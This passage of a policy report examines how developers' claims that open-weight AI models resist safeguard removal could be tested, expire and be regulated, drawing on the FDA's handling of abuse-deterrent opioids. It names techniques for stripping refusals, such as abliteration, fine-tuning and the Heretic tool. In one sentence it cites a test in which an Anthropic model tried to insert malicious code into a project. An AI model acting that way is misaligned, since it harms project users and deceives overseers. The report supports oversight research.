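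That was more than five years after the new tablet's launch and four years after the FDA had first noted signs of a shift to injection. The request didn't cover the crushable generics, which the FDA had decided in 2013 to leave on sale. The withdrawal therefore removed the hazards specific to the new tablet, but people could still inject oxymorphone.

This remedy was slow and incomplete, but it is stronger than any available for an open-weight model. The FDA can also revise a label when a deterrent stops working, and once a manufacturer stops shipping a tablet, people eventually use up the remaining supply. A developer can correct its claims and delete its own copy of the weights, but other people keep the copies they have downloaded.

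Removing a model from one website may not end its public distribution. Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, banned models that imitate real people after users made nonconsensual sexual images with them. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

### Online forums as an early warning

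People who defeat a safeguard often tell others, sometimes long before the effects appear in treatment records. In *Monitoring of Internet Forums to Evaluate Reactions*, McNaughton, Coplan and colleagues (2014) collected 6.9 million posts written on seven drug forums between January 2008 and September 2013. They wanted to know how users had responded to reformulated OxyContin and whether users had found ways around it.

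Trained readers found 37 distinct methods, and posters described 32 of them as workable. Of 5,677 posts that mentioned the new tablet, 825 discussed such methods and 498 reported abusing the tablet with one. Only 41 posts reported injecting and 128 snorting. The ratio of posts endorsing the drug for abuse to posts discouraging it fell to 43% of its earlier level after the reformulation.

The study, a collaboration between Purdue and a research company, emphasised how few posts reported successful abuse. Forum posts cannot show how common a method is, because most people who abuse drugs never write about it, but they are better evidence that a method exists. The 32 workable methods are therefore a reason for a regulator to repeat the laboratory tests, even if few people were using the methods at the time.

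For AI models, the equivalent would be to monitor forums and model-sharing sites from the day of release. This may be easier than monitoring drug forums. After OxyContin's reformulation, 69% of the posts that the researchers' search selected for close reading were not about the new tablet, partly because the old and new versions had the same name. People who share altered models, by contrast, usually name the original model and advertise that they removed its safeguards. However, a warning about a pill may come before most users have learned how to defeat it, while an altered model may already be available to everyone by the time anyone warns about it.

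### Why average difficulty is misleading for models

People have to defeat the deterrent in each pill separately, but they can all share one altered model. The average difficulty of defeating a safeguard therefore matters much less for models than for pills.

Suppose 1,000 people each try once to defeat a safeguard, and each has the same chance p of success. For pills, the expected number of successes is 1,000 × p. For a model, the important figure is the chance that at least one person succeeds:

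1 − (1 − p)^1,000

| Each person's chance of success | Expected number of people who defeat a pill | Chance that at least one person alters the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10 | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% |

Reducing each person's chance of defeating the safeguard from 10% to 1% prevents nine-tenths of the successes with pills, but if there are 1,000 attempts on the model, it barely changes the chance that someone publishes an altered copy. The developer would have to reduce each person's chance to about 0.01% to make a public altered copy unlikely, and further if there were more attempts.

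Average cost is misleading for the same reason. If 999 people would each have to spend $50,000 to remove a safeguard and one expert could do it for $500, the average cost is about $49,950. But if the expert publishes the result, everyone else pays only to download and run it. A developer should therefore report the lowest cost at which any tester succeeded. For pills, an average such as the mean drug-liking score makes more sense, because each user's experience depends on their own pill.

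The example exaggerates the difference somewhat. People share methods for defeating pills too, which raises everyone's chance of success, and an expert who alters a model may keep it private. Some users will lack the hardware to run a large model or won't know that the altered copy exists. But these limits on distribution don't depend on how well the safeguard resists tampering.

### Altered models in circulation

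In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). All three terms mean that someone has removed the model's safeguards. Abliteration targets the small part of a model's internals that determines whether it refuses a request. Heretic is a free tool for removing refusals.

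The figure of 6,500 is only a rough guide to the scale of the problem. Uploaders choose the tags themselves, so the count leaves out untagged altered models and probably includes several versions of the same model. It also doesn't show how many people downloaded each model, or why. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told Stokel-Walker that the tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine", and some users no doubt want such a model for legitimate security research or fiction.

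But some of the models are capable. Stokel-Walker found versions of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1, that uploaders described as suitable for offensive hacking. In September, the AI company Anthropic had found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, the model complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safeguards.

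The evidence of harm is clearer for altered image models. Casper and colleagues report that these have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The policy is less clear about models that will do these things only because someone has removed their refusals. In early October 2026, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another altered GLM-5.3 from the same uploader was still available in November, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The uploader said this version refused 7.5% of harmful requests.

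Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left similar ones up. If it removed the model because of its name, uploaders can evade the policy by choosing more discreet names. A better rule would depend on how the model behaves in tests, but Casper and colleagues point out that nobody yet has the infrastructure to test thousands of models. They add that hosting sites struggle to find models that break their rules.

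Hosting sites can still do some good by quickly removing models whose safeguards have been stripped, because this makes them harder to find for people who lack the skill to make their own. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but said that offering the altered models to everyone was different.

### Tracing a model's ancestry

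Hosting sites need to identify which model an altered file came from before they can enforce their rules, and regulators need to do the same before they can tell whether a safeguard has failed. This can be difficult because uploaders may rename the file, and some models have been modified several times by different people.

A model's weights can help show which model it was derived from. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so an altered copy remains much closer to the original than a model trained separately from scratch would be. Researchers have used such similarities to reconstruct family trees of models, and have developed statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Casper and colleagues call this model heritage inference, and suggest that it could help to enforce licences and to study what people do with open models.

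Developers can also add a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies the model. One type makes the model behave in an unusual way that only the developer knows to look for, and another adds a faint pattern to the weights. Others depend on the program that turns the model's predictions into text, but users who run the model themselves can switch those off. A watermark in the weights that is strong enough to survive further training may be easier for others to notice.

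With these tools, a hosting site could compare each new upload with known models. After removing an altered model, it could search for renamed copies instead of relying on tags. A developer could count the public descendants of its release, test a sample for missing safeguards, and report when the first descendant without them appeared.

Model tracing would be more reliable than some of the drug data. Poison centres recorded only six abuse calls that named a generic version of extended-release oxymorphone in the three years from mid-2013, and FDA staff suspected that callers were describing generics as Opana ER. But tracing works only on files that someone can inspect, so it would miss copies on private machines.

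### How a claim ages

A claim about tamper resistance can become outdated even if nobody publishes an altered copy, because computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the performance of computing hardware per dollar increases by a factor of about 1.4 each year, and that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of AI performance by a factor of about 3 each year. Together these would reduce the cost of reaching that level by a factor of about 4.2 a year.

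Suppose a regulator wants the cost of undoing a safeguard to stay above $10,000 for t years. If costs fall by a factor of g each year, the cost on the day of release must be at least

$10,000 × g^t

| Years of protection | Cost needed today if costs fall 1.4 times a year | Cost needed today if costs fall 4.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14,000 | $42,000 |
| 2 | $19,600 | $176,400 |
| 3 | About $27,000 | About $740,000 |

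The same formula gives an expiry date for a safeguard when the cost of undoing it is known. If that cost is $100,000 today, it would stay above $10,000 for almost seven years at the slower rate, but for only about 19 months at the faster one. Undoing the filtering in the models researchers have tested cost at most a few hundred dollars in computing, so a claim based on this threshold would already have been out of date when they were released.

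The faster rate may be too pessimistic for tampering. Much of the progress in algorithms comes from new ways of building and training models, but an attacker altering an existing model has to keep its design. The rate applies more directly to the cost of training a comparable model from scratch, which is the upper limit on the protection any safeguard can provide. For gpt-oss-120b, the computing cost of about $8 million would fall below $100,000 in roughly three years at the faster rate and 13 years at the slower one, so even a perfect safeguard on that model would eventually offer little protection.

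Neither rate allows for sudden changes, such as a new attack that makes a safeguard cheap to remove. The figures also leave out the skill required, which AI agents that can carry out the fine-tuning may reduce. The $10,000 threshold is also arbitrary, and although it might stop a teenager, it probably wouldn't stop a group that can afford a laboratory.

A claim about tamper resistance should have a test date and an expiry date. The developer could state the lowest cost of undoing the safeguard on the day of testing, how fast it expects that cost to fall, and when it expects the cost to reach an agreed threshold. The claim should expire on that date, or earlier if someone finds a cheaper attack or publishes a working altered copy of the model. To renew the claim, the developer should have outside testers repeat the attack with current methods and prices.

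When a claim expires, the developer has to stop advertising the safeguard, and businesses that use the model know they need other protection. But the model stays in circulation, and by then it may be as dangerous as it would have been without the safeguard. Before releasing the weights, the developer should ask whether it would be acceptable for everyone to have the unprotected model on the expiry date. If not, the safeguard only delays the harm, and the release is justified only if other defences will be ready by then.

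## Who has legal power over claims about open-weight models

An expiry date on a safety claim achieves little unless someone can make the developer stop advertising the safeguard after that date. The FDA has that power over drug labels. For AI models, several authorities each have part of it, and most can act only after the weights are public.

### Why companies follow guidance that doesn't bind them

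The FDA's 2015 guidance only recommends studies, and drug companies are free to propose others, but they take it seriously because of the FDA's legal powers. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves both the drug and the wording of its label. After approval, the FDA can require further studies, as it did for reformulated OxyContin, and can order label changes when new safety information appears. A company that violates these requirements can be fined up to $250,000 per violation, and up to $10 million in a single proceeding if it persists. Selling a drug with false or misleading labelling is the crime of misbranding, to which the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty in 2007.

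Requiring approval before sale also puts the burden of proof on the company, which must convince the FDA's reviewers before it can put the words "expected to deter" on a label. In a misbranding case, the government has to prove that a claim was false or misleading, and the OxyContin case ended 11 years after the drug's launch. Most of the laws that now apply to claims about AI work more like misbranding law than like approval before sale.

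### The Federal Trade Commission and the reasonable-basis rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US law against deceptive business practices, whatever the product. Under its 1984 policy statement on advertising, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The amount of evidence required depends on the product, the claim, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would consider adequate. If an advertisement refers to a particular test, the company must have that test.

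A developer making a claim such as "withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning" would need a test that showed this. A bare claim of "tamper resistance" would be harder to support, because experts would probably expect tests of several kinds of attack, with many attempts at each.

The FTC has already applied the rule to AI products. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's 2025 complaint, the company had trained the model only to classify academic writing, and the tool was 53% accurate in independent tests on general text. The final order requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence before claiming that such tools are effective. The company must also keep that evidence, tell customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance for several years.

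Workado mistakenly tested its product under one condition and sold it for use under another. A developer makes a similar mistake if it measures how often the unaltered model refuses harmful requests and then advertises the downloadable weights as resistant to misuse. Mistral was more careful, stating its refusal rate as an average over named test sets. But the FTC also considers what an advertisement implies, so it could ask what a reasonable customer would conclude from such a figure in an announcement of open weights.

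Evolv Technology sold AI-based security scanners, many of them to schools. The FTC alleged in 2024 that Evolv had exaggerated the scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless items such as laptops. In one school, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. The settlement forbids unsupported claims about detection, false alarms and cost savings. It also let some schools cancel their contracts. Cancelling a contract for an open-weight model would not remove the copies already downloaded.

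The FTC can act against deceptive claims about a free model because the law covers deception "in or affecting commerce" and doesn't require a sale. Facebook was free to use when the company agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over its privacy promises. A free model can affect commerce by attracting customers to the developer's paid services. The FTC's authority is much weaker over non-profit groups and universities, and a research paper is not normally an advertisement. The FTC would therefore find it difficult to challenge *Deep Ignorance*, but not to challenge a company that quoted the paper's results to sell a model.

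The main weakness of deception law is that it protects people who rely on a claim, such as a business that chooses a model for its advertised safeguards. Someone defrauded with the help of an altered copy of the model has probably never heard of the claim. The FTC can also act against unfair practices that injure consumers who could not reasonably avoid the injury, but it would have to show that the benefits of the release did not outweigh the harm. That case would be much harder to win than one about a false number in an advertisement.

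The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks it. The FTC also doesn't tell developers in advance which tests would be enough to support a claim, whereas the FDA does this for drugs.

### California's ban on misleading statements

California has a law specifically for the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law prohibits the developers it covers from making "materially false or misleading statements" about catastrophic risk from their models, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Large developers are also prohibited from making such statements about whether they comply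 with their own published safety framework, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

SB 53 also requires large developers, before releasing a new model, to publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that developers can do this in a model card. A claim about tamper resistance in a model card could therefore be unlawful if it were materially misleading about catastrophic risk.

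That last condition excludes many claims. The statute, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The ban could cover a false claim that a model resists helping people make biological weapons, but it would not cover a false claim that an image model resists making sexual images of children, even though the evidence of harm from altered models is clearest for those images.

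The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors, each of which can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second. The upper limit for the whole run is therefore

2.1 million × 3,600 × 2 × 10^15 ≈ 1.5 × 10^25

This is only 15% of the threshold, and processors run well below their maximum speed in real training runs. OpenAI's largest models may well be covered, but a misleading statement about gpt-oss-120b alone would probably not be.

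Legislators also softened the ban while the bill was under discussion. They exempted statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The good-faith exemption is sensible because tests in this field can go wrong by accident, as the RepNoise developers' own test did. The maximum penalty applies to each violation, but $1 million is small compared with the roughly $8 million of computing that went into gpt-oss-120b. The penalty also applies only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

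Another objection is that the safest way to avoid a misleading statement is to say nothing. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong discussion, raises this concern about interviews and blog posts. The required reports limit the problem, because large developers must publish their risk assessments. But that duty doesn't require them to test a tampered copy of a model, so a developer that has never done so can truthfully leave the subject out.

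### New York and the federal threat to state laws

New York's counterpart to California's SB 53 is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* compared the two when they were still bills. Both banned misleading statements about how developers manage catastrophic risk, but New York's gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California's gave them 15 days. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

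These laws may not last in their present form. A January 2026 memorandum from the US attorney general, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, set up a group of lawyers to challenge state AI laws (Justice Department, 2026). The group cannot cancel a law itself. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that Congress has not overridden the state laws, so the administration has to rely on lawsuits and other executive action. The group's first target appears to have been a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which the company xAI had challenged in April, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The Justice Department does not seem to have sued over SB 53.

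Congress could override the state laws directly. A draft bill released in June 2026 would have blocked state rules on AI model development for three years. An accompanying document said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Roll Call, 2026).

In July the draft's sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. The bill would come closer to the FDA's system than any current US law. The Commerce Department would license independent organisations to assess the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected,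 unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning. The FDA has no comparable power over the laboratories that drug companies hire, but it reads their data itself.

The bill lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" that calls for a new risk assessment. A developer that had offered a model only on its own servers would have to publish a new report before releasing the weights. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), violations could cost up to $1 million a day, so a report published 30 days late could cost up to $30 million.

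The bill also bears on the claim that a model adds little to what is already available. It excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if the source is not an AI foundation model. A developer could therefore cite a textbook but not a rival's open model, which would prevent risk from rising gradually as each release is compared with the last. However, another part of the definition counts help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", and it makes no exception for help available from foundation models. A developer's lawyers would surely argue that a rival's open model makes the help public.

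The bill counts unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report. Amazon's licence for Ergo forbids users to circumvent the safeguards, so if Ergo were large enough to qualify as a frontier model, every copy with its safeguards removed might be a reportable incident. But a developer whose licence allowed any modification would have no modifications to report. California's legislators avoided some of this problem by counting several kinds of incident only when they cause harm.

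### A federal review that leaves out open models

The US government can also examine some models before release, if their developers agree. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

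The resulting framework covers only closed models, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which relied on people briefed at the White House in August. The framework also specifies that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model.

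The exclusion may be temporary. On 4 August, officials told AI companies that they were considering adding open models to the framework (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models that reached the capabilities of the leading closed models. No public confirmation seems to have followed, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

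Even if the government adds open models, the review as ordered would not verify claims about them. It measures how good a model is at hacking, not how hard its safeguards are to remove or whether it could help with biology. Because the test is classified, customers also could not see what a model had passed. An FDA label at least gives doctors the agency's conclusion and the main results of the human studies.

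### The European Union

The European Union (EU) has the broadest legal powers over open-weight models. Its AI Act applies extra rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate smaller models as having systemic risk. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Developers of any model with systemic risk, open or closed, must assess and reduce the risks, test the model against attacks and report serious incidents.

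The threshold is a tenth of California's, but gpt-oss-120b would fall below it if the processors ran at half their maximum speed or less. In that case, the extra rules would apply only if the Commission designated the model.

A voluntary Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Signatories to its safety and security chapter promise safeguards that are robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how they plan to release the model. For open weights, a high refusal rate in the unaltered model is therefore not enough. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the Code recognises how hard it is to monitor an open model after release and puts more weight on safeguards before release, documentation and warning later users about risks. Mistral and Amazon have signed the Code.

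The Code sets no numerical threshold for "robust enough", in steps or in dollars. The FDA also declines to set a minimum effect for drugs, but it can refuse a label until the evidence satisfies its reviewers. The Commission makes no comparable decision, because developers don't need its approval to release a model.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. A recall could remove official copies from European websites, but not the files on people's own machines. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it misleading information. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These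 powers are four months old, so it is too early to judge how the Commission will use them on open models.

The Act also barely covers people who remove safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Restoring the filtered protein models took less than 0.5% of their pretraining data. Legal responsibility therefore stays with the original developer, who can at least test the model's resistance to tampering before release.

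### The United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute probably has more experience testing safeguards than any of the authorities above, but it cannot block a release or compel a developer to submit a model. Developers give it access voluntarily. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that the UK had no specific rules for advanced open-weight models, though they expected the government to propose an AI bill that year.

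The institute's influence comes mainly from what it publishes. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites the institute's report that an Anthropic model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project during a test. The institute can download an open-weight model like anyone else and attack it without permission, so it depends less on developers' cooperation than it does with closed models. It still needs that cooperation to test a model before release.

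Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. It could use this power against false claims in a chatbot advertisement, but many customers for open weights are businesses, which the consumer law behind this power doesn't protect.

### The powers compared

| Authority | Who can demand evidence | When | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
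| FDA, for opioids | FDA | Before and after sale | Refusal of approval or wording, fines, prosecution |
| FTC | FTC | After the claim | Order to stop, then fines if the company breaks it |
| California, SB 53 | Large developers must publish risk assessments; the attorney general enforces | Before or at release | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | State authorities, from January 2027 | Before and after release | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
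| US federal review | Nobody; developers volunteer closed models | Before release | None in the order |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Commerce Department and licensed assessors | Before and after release | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Mostly after release | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal or recall |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nobody; developers volunteer | Before or after release | Published findings |

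No authority over AI can edit a developer's claim before the public sees it, as the FDA does with drug labels. The closest substitute would combine California's requirement that developers publish an assessment with the FTC's power to demand the evidence behind a claim. If an agency specified the evidence needed for each type of claim, the FTC could use that list to decide what counts as a reasonable basis, and developers would know the standard before making a claim.

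### Developers in other countries

Many leading open-weight models come from China, where American and European authorities have little power over the developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer saying of the US review, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". China's rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues say they mostly concern content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

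Licences have not solved the problem either. Meta's licence forbade military use of its models, yet people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

A regulator can instead target the companies that distribute a model. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the US to ban open models that fail a safety assessment. He argues that most people would get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. He answers the objection that only criminals would then have the banned models by saying that governments ban guns despite the same argument.

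The comparison with guns overstates what a ban could achieve, because someone has to manufacture and smuggle each illegal gun, while one surviving copy of a model can supply everyone. A ban would still keep most businesses from using the model, but it would least affect the well-funded groups most capable of causing a catastrophe.

Regulators can act on claims about a model more easily than on copies of it. If an American cloud company offers a Chinese model and repeats the developer's statement that its safeguards resist tampering, the American company is making the claim too, and the FTC can ask for the evidence behind it. A foreign developer that puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market must appoint a representative in the EU, even if the model is open. Neither rule helps if the developer makes no claims and has no business in the country.

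MacCarthy sees international agreement as the remedy for the remaining cases, starting with talks between the US and China. He adds that exempting open models from US reviews gives away leverage, since Chinese developers want access to the American market. That argument depends on their needing the market. A developer that gives its weights away earns nothing directly when an American downloads them, though it may earn money from paid access to the same model.

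### The case against approval before release

Opponents of an FDA for AI have several good arguments. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that an agency with power to approve models would be open to capture by industry and to political pressure, and might punish companies the government dislikes. The risk is greater for AI models than for drugs because models produce speech.

Cato's main example, however, is an informal system. After Anthropic expanded access to two of its models in 2026, the White House invoked export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the US. This was so hard to implement that Anthropic shut the models down until private negotiations ended the controls. Cato concludes that such a process is in some ways worse than a formal licence, because an agency acting under a statute would have to give reasons and hear appeals. It wants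 Congress to set clear limits. Its argument is also a reason to prefer published evidence rules to a secret framework.

Lost research is a drawback specific to restricting open models. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, lists slower progress in AI safety among the drawbacks of restricting weights, along with the risk that talent and investment would move abroad. Much of the research on tamper resistance supports the concern about safety progress. Qi and colleagues could expose the weakness of TAR and RepNoise only because they had the defended models, and the TamperBench attacks on 21 models required the weights of every one. Structured access, in which approved researchers get the weights under supervision, would preserve some of this work. But someone would have to choose the researchers,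 and a developer might prefer those unlikely to embarrass it.

Delay also makes the evidence less useful. The FDA aims to decide on most standard applications for new drugs in about ten months. If the cost of undoing a safeguard falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, the fast rate considered earlier, a safeguard that cost $10,000 to undo when its developer applied would cost about $3,000 to undo by the time of approval. After a 30-day review, it would still cost about $8,900. A regulator would therefore need a deadline measured in weeks. Mistral's three weeks of outside testing show that a developer can accept a delay that short.

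Another objection is that reviewing safeguards is pointless if users can remove them in minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning the model or by training another model on its answers. This is true but not very persuasive, because the company behind a closed model can watch for such attempts and stop them. A better response is to review a tampered copy before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

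Rules based on size would also miss some harmful models. The NTIA report points out that people make sexual images of children with models of fewer than 10 billion parameters, well below the sizes that most proposals for advanced models cover. Lowering the threshold would cover thousands of small developers and university groups that could not afford an application like those required for drugs.

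Approving claims would avoid many of these burdens. A university group could publish its weights without permission, and only a developer that wanted to advertise a safeguard would have to supply evidence. The computing for a basic tampering test costs tens or hundreds of dollars on small models, although a study like OpenAI's costs far more. American courts would probably also be more receptive to this approach. Some commenters told NTIA that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, a view other lawyers dispute, but courts do not extend that protection to misleading advertising.

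However, a developer could still release a dangerous model under a rule about claims, as long as it described the model honestly or said nothing about its safety. To stop such a release, a government would need power over the model itself. The EU has some of that power but would normally use it after the weights are released. The FRONTIER Act would add an assessment before release, but only for developers large enough to qualify.

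## A tiered set of claims for open-weight models, applied to two examples

A rule about safety claims needs to list the statements developers may make and the evidence each one requires. The four-level scheme below is a new proposal that no regulator has adopted. It borrows from the FDA's opioid labels and from earlier work on testing AI safeguards.

### Earlier proposals for judging safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular retests, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute wants outside parties to gather some of the evidence or assess it.

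*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) goes further and turns test results into an estimate of harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's example, testers try to get around a chatbot's safeguards while the developer records how long it takes. The developer then estimates how many would-be attackers would give up before spending that much time.

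Suppose 100 beginners want to carry out an attack. Forty of them would work on it for at least 10 weeks, 10 for at least 20 weeks and 5 for at least 30 weeks. Suppose also, for simplicity, that everyone who works long enough succeeds.

| Help available | Weeks needed | People who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 30 | 5 |
| Unprotected chatbot | 10 | 40 |
| Chatbot whose safeguards take 10 weeks to get around | 20 | 10 |

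The unprotected chatbot adds 35 successful attacks and the protected one adds 5, so the safeguards prevent 30.

Clymer and colleagues wrote this for chatbots on a developer's own servers. Their imaginary developer bans suspicious accounts, updates its defences every 24 hours and can restrict access if the estimated risk is too high. An open-weight developer can do none of this for copies that people have downloaded. Once someone publishes an altered copy, the other attackers no longer need the extra 10 weeks, and the number who succeed returns to 40. The developer can still measure the effort an attack takes, but the fastest tester's result matters more than the average.

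In another kind of safety case, called an "inability" case, the developer argues that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm, rather than relying on safeguards. Google DeepMind describes this argument in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), and the UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions it as an alternative. For an open-weight model, the argument has to hold for altered copies too.

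Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers release green-zone models in full, release yellow-zone models in stages or to restricted groups, and hold back red-zone models. Tse and colleagues also distinguish attackers by resources, from ordinary users to teams with as much money and skill as a developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) applies a similar ranking of attackers to protections built into computer chips. Defeating the protection should cost weaker attackers more than obeying the rules, and stronger attackers should leave detectable evidence.

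Ranking attackers makes more sense for chips than for open-weight models, because physically opening one chip leaves the others intact. As Tse and colleagues point out, once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards, ordinary users can download the modified version. The scheme below therefore has no separate rating for protection against amateurs.

### The four levels

The table gives a sample sentence for each level, with invented figures and "Modelname" in place of the product's name.

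| Level | Permitted sentence | Required warning | What ends the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuses as shipped | "In May 2027, the downloadable version of Modelname refused 95% of harmful requests in test A and answered 90% of harmless ones." | "Users can remove these refusals." | A new version, or outside testers who cannot reproduce the figures |
| 2. Costly to undo | "In May 2027, outside testers using methods B, C and D did not restore ability E for less than $20,000." | "Other methods may cost less. Anyone can use a copy that someone else has altered." | The expiry date, a cheaper attack or a working altered copy in public |
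| 3. Limited danger once undone | "In May 2027, after outside testers spent $1 million on tampering, Modelname scored below danger level F in test G." | "Better tools or further training could make it more dangerous." | The expiry date, or a tester who reaches the danger level |
| 4. Reduced misuse after release | "Between 2027 and 2029, Modelname's safeguards reduced misuse H by 30%, judged against models I and J." | "Misuse is still possible, and some people may have switched to other models." | Later data that contradict the result or show a shift to something worse |

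For a refusal claim (level 1), the developer has to test the file that people download, because the version on its own servers may have extra filters that can change without notice. SecureBio tracks changes in model responses with BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts written by experts. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of the hazardous prompts in early October and about 80% a month later. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless or borderline prompts at first and 56.7% within a week. Both changes came from filters outside the model. The label should show how often the model refuses hazardous prompts and how often it answers harmless or borderline ones, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the hazardous prompts alone.

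A refusal claim is the easiest to earn, but it has some value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards.

The sentence for a resistance claim (level 2) describes what testers achieved. "Cannot be undone for less than $20,000" would cover every possible attack, including those nobody has tried. The testers should report the cost of their cheapest successful attack, with computing, data and labour listed separately. If no attack succeeds, they should report how much they spent trying.

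Outside testers also need permission to test a model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues write that some major open-weight developers do not consistently protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and that some use legal terms to obstruct this testing. Amazon's licence for Ergo forbids deliberately circumventing its safeguards, and that ban could be read to cover researchers. A developer that wants to make a resistance claim should have to permit these tests in its licence.

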